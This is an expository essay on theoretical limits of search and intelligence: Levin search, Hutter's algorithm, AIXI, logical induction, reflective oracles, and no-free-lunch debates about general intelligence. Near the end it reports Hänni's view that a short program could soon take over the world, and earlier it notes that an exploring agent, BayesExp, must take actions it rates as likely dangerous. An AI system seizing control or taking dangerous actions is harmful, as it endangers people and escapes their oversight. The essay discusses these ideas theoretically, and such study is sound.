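If a 10-bit program finds and checks a solution in 1,000 steps, Levin search needs at most about a million steps. If the shortest solver also takes 1,000 steps but is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the bound is about 10³³ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would take 40 million years to perform that many.

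Diagonalisation cannot produce a solvable problem of this kind that defeats Levin search, because some program prints the solution and the search will reach it. But if the problem has no solution, the search runs for ever, so it is only a partial procedure.

The factor 2ᵏ depends on the programming language. If designers give a useful routine a short code, programs that use it become shorter and the search finds them sooner. But the designers must know which routines are useful, so part of the speed comes from their knowledge. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully to difficult machine-learning problems, provided they used it carefully.

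### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is little help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Marcus Hutter's own algorithm covers any problem with an exact formal specification, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. It divides its time among three processes:

- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all the proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the right answer and never exceeds a stated time limit.
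- Another 10 per cent goes to calculating these time limits for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on.

Let p be any program with such a proof, and let t(x) be its time limit on input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c

steps, where s(x) is the time needed to calculate t(x). The constants d and c depend on p but not on x.

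Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps. Suppose an undiscovered method takes only some multiple of n² log n steps, and the formal system can prove this. For large enough tables, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about five times that many steps.

The constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice. It covers the steps spent searching for the proof, and it roughly doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. These steps become a negligible part of the running time only for inputs so large that no computer could process them.

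Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the formal system also cannot prove the algorithm correct. An inconsistent system would prove that wrong programs are right, and the algorithm might then run one of them. If the system could prove that the algorithm never errs, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent system. Anyone who relies on the algorithm has to trust the formal system on other grounds.

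### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. We can choose the size of the improvement in advance. For example, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by one that needs at most n steps wherever the original takes 2ⁿ, again with finitely many exceptions. The replacement can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

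This does not contradict Hutter's result, because his guarantee covers only programs that the formal system can prove correct. Let q be a program that is exponentially faster than Hutter's algorithm on one of Blum's problems. If the system could prove q correct, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find the proof, and on large inputs it would be slower than q by at most a constant factor. It is exponentially slower, so the system has no proof that q is correct. Blum's theorem therefore shows that Hutter's guarantee cannot be extended to all correct programs.

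Blum's problems have no best possible method, so neither a person nor a machine could find one.

### AIXI

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm start with a fully stated problem, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn what its actions lead to while acting. In 2000 Hutter defined an ideal agent for this situation, *AIXI*, which Rathmanner and Hutter describe as combining optimal inference with optimal decision-making.

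At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate and gives simpler ones more weight, as Solomonoff induction does with sequences. It follows the policy with the highest weighted total of expected rewards:

AIXI = the policy π that maximises Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν).

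Here ν ranges over the environments and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. V(π, ν) is π's expected total reward in ν, with later rewards counting for less.

Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no program can compute AIXI. But programs can come as close to AIXI's total reward as we like. Distant rewards count for little, so a program only needs a table of AIXI's responses to all short histories. Such a table exists for every length of history, but no program can compute the tables for all lengths.

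Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which competes only with agents limited to t steps and l bits. It needs about t · 2ˡ steps, so its running time, like Levin search's, grows exponentially with program length.

No agent, computable or not, can do best in every environment. Suppose an agent's first action is to turn left. In one possible environment, turning left first gives a reward of 0 for ever and turning right first gives a reward of 1 for ever. An agent that turns right does badly in the environment where these rewards are swapped. This is a short diagonal argument, and it applies to people as well as to AIXI. A *self-optimising* agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* accepts that no universal agent can do this in general.

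### A bad universal machine

Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI depends on the choice of universal machine. In Solomonoff induction, more data eventually correct a bad choice, but Leike and Hutter show that this is not guaranteed for AIXI. An agent's actions determine which data it receives, so a bad choice can prevent it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it.

For any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that makes AIXI give about 99 per cent of its weight to a threatening environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after any other action. The remaining 1 per cent goes to the usual mixture of environments.

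Any other action then has an expected value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If doing nothing has an expected value of even 0.05, AIXI does nothing, although another policy might earn 0.9. The threatening environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions while AIXI does nothing, so no observation ever lowers the weight of the threat.

The machine that causes this is fairly close to an ordinary one, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with only seven extra bits. Leike and Hutter still regard such machines as unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one.

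In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the sum that defines AIXI as a measure of intelligence. AIXI scores highest by definition, but only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. Changing the machine can make AIXI score close to the minimum, or make an agent that does nothing score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

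*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* adds a choice of weights, the "Gödel prior", that stops AIXItl from taking any action at all.

More exploration reduces the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* recommends *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Such an agent will sometimes ignore the threat and discover that it was empty. But some threats are real, and Leike and Hutter point out that an earlier exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

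### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The 87,653rd digit of π either is or is not a 7, and whichever is true follows from the axioms. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure about whether this digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit.

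*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them day by day. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. A separate program slowly publishes theorems.

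*Traders* are programs that read each day's market prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. An outcome counts as possible if simple logic and the theorems published so far do not rule it out. A trader is *efficient* if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

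A program can run such a market in three stages:

1. It goes through a list of all the efficient traders, adding more each day, and limits how much each can lose.
2. It combines their orders into those of one large trader, giving traders further down the list less weight.
3. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Suitable prices exist because Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

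A single condition on the market has many consequences. For example, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Otherwise a trader could keep buying or selling these shares at a profit.

A logical inductor also keeps the price of a sentence from approaching zero if the axioms never refute it, even if they never prove it either. A trader could start with a dollar and buy one share in such a sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. The trader would never spend more than a dollar. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect endlessly many shares, each of which might pay a dollar as long as the sentence remained unrefuted. A logical inductor's prices prevent any trader from making such unlimited potential gains while risking only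 a limited amount.

By similar reasoning, the price of an unproved sentence does not approach a dollar. A logical inductor that receives the theorems of Peano arithmetic therefore never becomes certain, even in the limit, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Lucas assumes that a reasoner either sees that a system is consistent or fails to see it, whereas a logical inductor assigns the system's consistency a probability between 0 and 1.

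The market takes longer to run than any of the traders on its list. A slower trader could evaluate long computations before the market does, and bet on the results. The time limit on traders is partly a convenience, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience (2017)* notes that this particular limit is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit gives a faster market with less reliable prices.

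Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for prioritising questions. Most of its guarantees describe its behaviour in the long run, and the known bounds on how long they take to hold are weak.

### A sentence about its own price

Diagonalisation gives a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth a dollar, so traders should buy. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false and its shares are worthless, so traders should sell.

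The continuity rule excludes a trader who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other. Such a trader would leave the market with no stable price. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must buy less and less as the price rises towards some point in between, and then begin to sell. With a new sentence of this kind each day, the market's price approaches 50 cents.

Each of these sentences is still either true or false. If the price of χ is 49.9999 cents, χ is true, and anyone who reads the price exactly can see that it is. But no trader can make a large profit from knowing this, because its orders must be nearly the same at 49.9999 cents as at 50. As with a Gödel sentence, an observer outside the system can know something the system cannot use.

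### Reflective oracles

The difficulty gets worse when two reasoners try to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Giving both an oracle for ordinary programs does not help, because each opponent then has an oracle too and is no longer an ordinary program.

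*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A machine that uses a *reflective oracle* can ask it about any machine that uses the same oracle, including itself. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle always answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

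The diagonal program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, so "yes" would be wrong. "No" fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. At that threshold, a random answer is correct.

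The same method works for other thresholds. If the program queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.3, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all machines at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without running its opponent. The agent describes to the oracle a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks whether this probability exceeds one half. It does exactly when action 1 is better, so one question is enough. For example, if u₁ = 0.8 and u₀ = 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes action 1.

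Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player therefore chooses heads with probability one half. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, whereas game theorists usually assume that players can randomise.

The solution depends on the fact that no program can calculate a reflective oracle's exact probabilities for every question. If a program could calculate the chance of a "yes" to the question about itself, it could output 0 whenever that chance was at least one half and 1 otherwise, and the contradiction would return.

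### Learning to predict other learners

The oracle can also help players who do not know each other's strategies. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives a positive probability to what the others will actually do, a condition they called a *grain of truth*. The condition is hard to satisfy because each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the others, and that strategy may fall outside the set the others considered.

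A small set of strategies can meet the condition. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then stop for good, or stop earlier if betrayed. The best reply to this belief is another strategy of the same kind. But the set of all computable strategies has Putnam's problem, because a mixture of all of them is not computable.

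*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to build a set that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. When players with such beliefs repeat a known game, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. With Thompson sampling, this is true even if they must learn the rules as they play.

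Jan Leike and colleagues first showed in 2016 that a suitable oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a trial-and-error procedure can approximate its probabilities. But a player using an approximation cannot in general tell how accurate it is.

All the players must also use the same oracle. This matters in games with several equilibria, such as one in which two drivers must both keep left or both keep right. Everyone keeps left under one reflective oracle and right under another, so drivers with different oracles could crash. Real agents would need another way to form a shared expectation, such as a traffic law.

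### Four ways round the diagonal step

Levin search, Hutter's algorithm and logical induction take more time than the rivals they have to match. Diagonalising against a logical inductor still produces a trader that exploits it, but that trader runs too slowly to count as efficient. A slower inductor could resist this trader too, but even slower traders could exploit that inductor. The Ackermann function similarly lies outside the primitive recursive functions because it grows faster than any of them.

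AIXI avoids Putnam's construction by giving up computability. No program can run it, so no computable environment can work out all its actions in advance and reward the opposite every time. An environment can still punish it for ever for a single action.

Reflective oracles use randomness to survive diagonalisation. A diagonal program reverses whatever answer it receives, but reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss. This is useful when a probability is an acceptable answer, as in a game, but not when someone needs to know whether a particular program halts.

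Other guarantees, including the consistency of a logical inductor's probabilities and the accuracy of an approximate reflective oracle, hold only in the limit. Adding a computable rule for when to stop and use the current estimate makes the diagonal step possible again, as it does for approximations to Solomonoff induction.

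## The no-free-lunch theorem and the claim that every intelligence is specialised

Levin search and logical induction are general methods, but their generality makes them slow. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, published in 1997, states that every search method, including random search, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This seems to imply that general methods have no advantage, and critics of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often cite the theorem as proof that all intelligence is specialised.

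### Three places to look

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider problems in which each of finitely many points has a value. A searcher looks at one point at a time, learns its value, and uses everything seen so far to choose the next, never looking at the same point twice.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C. There are eight such functions, and the searcher wants to find a point with the value 1.

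| Values at A, B, C | Looks in order A, B, C | Looks in order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take a total of 11 looks across the seven functions that contain a 1, an average of about 1.57 per function. Every other order has the same total, and choosing the next point based on earlier values doesn't help. Before each look, exactly half of the functions that fit the values seen so far have a 1 at any given unseen point, so no unseen point is a better choice than another.

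A similar count proves the general theorem. Let d be a list of values that a searcher might see in its first m looks. The searcher's rule and the list together determine which m points it visits, and so they fix the function's values there and leave the other values free. If there are n points and k possible values, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the list, whatever the rule. In the example, the list 0, 1 comes from two functions under every search order. For any two searchers a and b, therefore,

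Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over all functions f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen has the same average for both searchers. A program that looks for the highest value by always moving uphill does no better, on average, than one that always moves downhill.

The rule against repeats matters because a searcher who looks at A twice wastes a look. Wolpert and Macready count only looks at new points and ignore running time, so their theorem does not distinguish a method that takes a second to choose its next point from one that takes a century.

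### Equal weight on every problem

The tie depends on giving all eight functions the same weight. In general, a method's expected result is

Σ_f P(f) · (the method's result on f),

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. Wolpert and Macready say that a method does well when it is "aligned" with these probabilities. If all problems are equally probable, no method is better aligned than any other.

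If the values never fall from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. On the functions that contain a 1, a searcher who starts at C finds one on the first look, while a searcher who starts at A and moves right needs two looks on average. Knowing only that the values change at most once, in either direction, also helps. The best plan is then to look at A and, after a 0, skip to C. This takes 7 looks in total over the five functions that contain a 1, compared with 8 for either order in the table and about 7.7 for a random order.

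Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search methods tie on average over a set of equally likely functions. The set must be closed under shuffling, so that rearranging the values of any function in it gives a function that is also in it. The set 001, 010, 100 meets this condition, and every search order needs two looks on average to find the 1. Few sets qualify, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions with three points and two values, and 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ with ten points and two values.

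If some functions are more probable than others, a tie requires every function to be as probable as each of its shuffled versions. Weather records don't meet this condition, since neighbouring days tend to have similar temperatures and shuffling the days would remove this pattern. Igel and Toussaint show that any nontrivial limit on how sharply values can change between neighbouring points breaks the condition. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that ties occur only in a few extreme cases.

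Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorem doesn't imply that all problems should be weighted equally, but adds that knowing the weights are unequal isn't enough to choose a method. Starting at C is best if the values rise from left to right and worst if they fall. If we average over all possible ways of weighting the problems, the methods tie again.

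Wolpert illustrates this with *cross-validation*, in which a scientist holds back some data, tests several methods on it and keeps the most accurate. If all problems are given equal weight, a scientist who kept the least accurate method would predict new cases just as well on average. No sensible scientist would do that, so people must be relying on some assumption about the world, as much as machines do. Wolpert says that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally. He traces the worry to David Hume, who questioned what justifies any inference from past cases to new ones.

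### Averages and worst cases

Diagonalisation needs no weights, because it builds a single problem on which a given method does badly. An opponent can do this to the search order A, B, C by answering 0 for as long as possible, which produces the function 001. The order C, B, A finds the 1 immediately but does badly on the function 100. The no-free-lunch theorem implies nothing about any single function. It also doesn't depend on a program's description, so it applies equally to a searcher guided by uncomputable insight.

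Two methods with equal averages can have very different worst cases. Suppose one method needs ten fewer looks than its rival on one problem and one more look on each of ten others. The two tie on average, but the first is never more than one look behind. Wolpert and Macready point out that their theorem allows such differences. Conversely, a method with a bad worst case can still have a good average, as a predictor does if the sequences that defeat it are rare.

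### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He reasoned that no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems, so an intelligent system can be understood only in relation to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

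Yudkowsky answered on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. He then ranks some predictors by the range of regular environments they do well in. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent suits one kind of coin. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction would detect any pattern that a short program can generate.

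This extra generality adds little to the loss even when it is useless. If 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of one half loses 1,000 bits, and Laplace's rule loses about 1,004.7. If all 1,000 are heads, the forecaster still loses 1,000 bits, but Laplace's rule loses only about 10.

This convincingly answers Chollet's use of the theorem, but it also accepts part of his view. Yudkowsky measures generality relative to the kind of world we live in and agrees that human intelligence suits a particular, though very broad, class of problems. They still disagree about how broad that class is and how much broader a machine's could be, which no theorem about equally weighted problems can settle.

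Chollet also offered empirical arguments. He doubted that a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes. Yudkowsky granted that the part of the brain that controls movement may be that specialised, but replied that people using their whole intelligence learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did, and have walked on the Moon.

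He also suggests a test for any argument against superhuman AI: whether it would also show that people cannot be far more capable than chimpanzees. The no-free-lunch argument fails this test because people and chimpanzees perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, even though only people have built rockets.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, dismisses the no-free-lunch theorem as uninteresting because nobody needs a mind that does well in every environment. It proposes a more plausible limit, which is that a generalist might still be far weaker than a specialist that takes the same effort to build. In its example, a mind's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. If minds with scores of (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build, their powers are 1,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is more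 powerful.

These numbers are invented, so they show only that such a limit is conceivable. One commenter's evidence against it is that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution produced any animal specialised for that work, which would be surprising if generalists were poor at becoming specialists. This doesn't rule out a purpose-built specialist doing better still.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

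Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that people have general intelligence. On 22 December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that, like a Turing machine, they can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

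LeCun repeated his view at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that humans are "extremely specialised" and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine problems they don't understand (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). He also co-wrote a longer answer to Hassabis with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* defines universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources.

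Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people have either ability. They argue that even if a brain with unlimited resources would match a Turing machine, real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

This is also true of every physical machine. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of 100 bits amounts to a table with about 10³⁰ entries. Almost none of these tables have a description much shorter than the table itself, so no device we could build could store a typical one. The size of the space of possible functions therefore cannot show that people are more specialised than some other kind of mind.

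Hassabis's claim is too strong if taken literally, because Putnam showed that no computable learner can detect every computable pattern, however much data it receives. Hassabis is right if he means only that a person with unlimited paper could carry out any program, but a simple universal machine can do that without learning anything. The two men would disagree more usefully about which of the problems that arise in practice people can learn to solve, and how quickly.

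### A different target for AI

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to argue that human generality is an illusion. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the best player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen seems good only in comparison with other humans. The example does show a limit on how far practice can take a human. But generality is about how many different things someone can learn, and a chess program that beats Carlsen cannot learn to drive.

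They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. But the theorem gives specialists no overall advantage. If all problems have equal weight, a specialist's success in its own domain is offset by worse results elsewhere, so its average is the same as every other method's. A specialist does better when the problems match its assumptions, and a broad method's assumptions can likewise match a broad class of problems.

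Another of their arguments is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share. Long multiplication is one short method that covers infinitely many problems, and a person who has learned it does not need to study each product separately.

Their evidence from machine learning is better. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks have a common structure, but can reduce performance if they compete for the same parts of the model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made great progress by concentrating on one scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts. That seems likely when resources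 are limited, but a system with specialised parts and a rule for choosing among them is still one program.

They propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which avoids an endless list of tests. The target is still very broad. Many people would call a machine that could quickly learn any useful task generally intelligent, so much of the disagreement is about the word. The proposal also leaves "useful" undefined, and any measure of learning speed depends on which tasks we choose.

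### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the idea of general intelligence but give up a single scale for it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. No finite being can achieve every goal in every environment, so generality is a matter of degree.

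They argue that there is no natural way to list all possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count. Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 30 for handling objects, and another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, their averages are 60 and 55. If handling objects counts double, the averages become 50 and about 57, so the second system ranks higher.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of abilities *familiar intelligence*. They expect AI to show *strange intelligence*, meaning that it will do better than people at some tasks, do worse at others and sometimes make mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, may mislabel a picture because of changes that no person can see. People make peculiar errors too, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that they lack general intelligence, so one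 bizarre failure does not show that a machine lacks it. A high score on an IQ test does not settle the question either, since the machine may do badly at other tasks.

Even without a single scale, we can rank one system above another if it is better in every domain, because it then comes out ahead whatever weights we choose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI systems have a different architecture. This may be right, but it doesn't follow from the difference alone. An electronic calculator, for example, works quite differently from an abacus and is faster at practically every sum.

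Uneven abilities also don't imply that a mind uses many methods. Laplace's rule is a single formula, yet it predicts the tosses of a biased coin well and a sequence that alternates between heads and tails badly. So someone can accept everything Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about strange intelligence and still reject the no-recipe claim.

### Schlereth's impossibility argument

In 2025 Max Schlereth argued that AGI is mathematically impossible. He defines it as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. According to his main theorem, the "Infinite Choice Barrier", if a procedure answers every problem in an infinite collection, there is no upper limit on the size of its errors across those problems.

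The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. Schlereth applies it to the property of being nearly optimal on every problem. But a program can have a property even if no general test for that property exists. For example, it is easy to write a program that doubles a number, although no program can identify all the programs that do this. His conclusion also fails whenever errors have a maximum size, as when a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0.

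A diagonal argument like the one about hallucinations could replace the faulty step, but it would apply to people's answers too. Even with that change, the result would not apply to AGI as Schlereth defines it, because a program's error counts against human-level performance only if people do better on the same problem, and the theorem has no premise about what people can do.

Several of his other premises would rule out people as well. He argues that an algorithm works with a finite set of symbols and so cannot form a concept outside them. By this argument, a system trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. But Einstein explained that idea in a finite alphabet. New concepts can come from new combinations of old symbols, and two symbols are enough to encode any text.

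Schlereth also claims that an algorithm cannot construct new rules, but programs that rewrite themselves do exactly that.

The last limit he claims is that learning fails for quantities that vary so widely that they have no finite average. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. The average loss is infinite, but a person or a program with enough records can still learn that half of all losses are below 2. If the data do not allow a more exact forecast, people with the same data cannot make one either.

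Schlereth answers that people can decide where no computable method exists, though they may be wrong. A program that is allowed to be wrong can also decide, by guessing. The only premise that would exempt people is that some of their insights, such as Einstein's, are not algorithmic. Schlereth says these insights appear non-algorithmic, but his argument includes no independent evidence that they are.

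## Whether one finite method can produce competence in every domain

The no-free-lunch theorem allows one method to work on a very broad class of problems, provided those problems have something in common. The strongest argument that no such method explains intelligence comes from Kaarel Hänni, who writes about AI safety, in *an advent of thought* (March 2025). He argues that people keep inventing new ways to think, that there is no end to the useful ones, and that nobody will ever find a single formula behind them. His argument does not use the theorem or claim that minds are uncomputable.

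Hänni states his claims more firmly than he holds them. In the overview of *an advent of thought*, he typically gives each claim a probability of at least 85 per cent, and he says he kept many of the titles hyperbolic.

### Thinking as an endless endeavour

Hänni calls an endeavour infinite if, after any amount of progress, more genuine novelty remains than anyone has dealt with so far. Suppose progress means collecting weights from an endless supply. If they weigh 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a kilogram and so on, the first ten make up 99.9 per cent of the total. If each weighs a full kilogram, any finite collection is a negligible fraction of the total, so the endeavour is infinite in Hänni's sense. Hänni thinks mathematics is infinite in this way, and so is understanding how to think.

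An endless task can still be trivial. Someone who earns a point each day for pressing a button will never finish, but has nothing to learn after the first day. Hänni therefore considers a stricter definition, under which an endeavour is infinite only if no finite set of instructions for pursuing it is satisfactory.

He admits that he offers little justification for his claim that mathematics is infinite, and he argues mainly about what follows if it is. Ideas such as probability are tools for doing mathematics as well as part of its subject matter, so if mathematics is infinite, learning how to do it is infinite too. Doing mathematics is a kind of thinking, and ways of thinking are a kind of technology. He then infers that mathematics is infinite because technology is, and the two are very similar. As he notes, this argument is circular and shows only that either all these endeavours are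 infinite or none is.

Gödel's theorems do not justify Hänni's claim that mathematics will always offer novelty that mathematicians would find significant. They guarantee that every formal system that proves only truths leaves some truth out, but that truth may be dull. For example, each of the systems T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on adds a new consistency statement, but anyone who understands the rule would learn little from the millionth. The history of mathematics gives Hänni's claim some support, since solving one important problem has often led to others, but it cannot show that this will continue for ever.

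The fact that a subject can never be exhausted may also matter less in practice than it seems. A commenter called Ishual imagines an endless series of equally novel puzzles, each worth half as many points as the one before, so a player can soon earn nearly all the points. Similarly, a machine might learn all the mathematics that medicine or engineering needs while most of mathematics remained unexplored.

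### Minds made of their concepts

Hänni's fourth note, *general intelligence is not that definite*, is about how thinkers improve. Hänni's shortest account of thinking is that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". For example, a student new to linear algebra translates each problem about vectors into arithmetic with lists of numbers. An experienced mathematician thinks directly in terms of vectors and sees some answers at once, because the concept has gone from something to think about to part of how the mathematician thinks. Words, all of which people invented, become part of everyone's thinking in the same way.

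This makes trouble for anyone who hopes to explain a thinker as a fixed structure that fills up with content. Hänni gives two examples of such a structure. One is a program with a formal language, some axioms and a simple rule for deducing more truths, so that only its list of truths grows. The other has a built-in apparatus for modelling the world and adds new objects, and new kinds of object, as it learns. He thinks that any system of this sort will meet one of two fates:

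- If it keeps to its original ways of thinking, it will not prove any interesting theorem without more computing power than would fit in our galaxy.
- If it invents better ways of thinking, someone who knows only its original structure will not understand how it works.

He compares the second case to knowing the laws and starting state of a universe in which life later appears. Those laws and that state determine everything about the life, but a physicist who knows them may still know no biology.

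The dilemma fits the extreme cases well. A program that searches all strings for proofs is easy to understand but hopelessly slow. Mathematicians are much faster, but nobody fully understands how they find proofs. Hänni has no proof that every system must resemble one of these. His main reason for thinking so is that it would be bizarre if thinking didn't develop as technology does. He says he doesn't know whether his arguments rule out a fully understood system that proves Fermat's Last Theorem with less than a galaxy of computing power.

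### What Hänni concedes

Hänni allows that a finite description of intelligence may exist. He thinks humanity in its present state probably has one, though it would be large. He is also fairly sure that some Python program of 1,000 lines, running on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would start a process that soon took over the world and led to an advanced technological future.

His point is that describing something is much easier than understanding it. The positions of a cube's eight corners describe it completely, yet many people who could list them would never notice that the cube's 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals.

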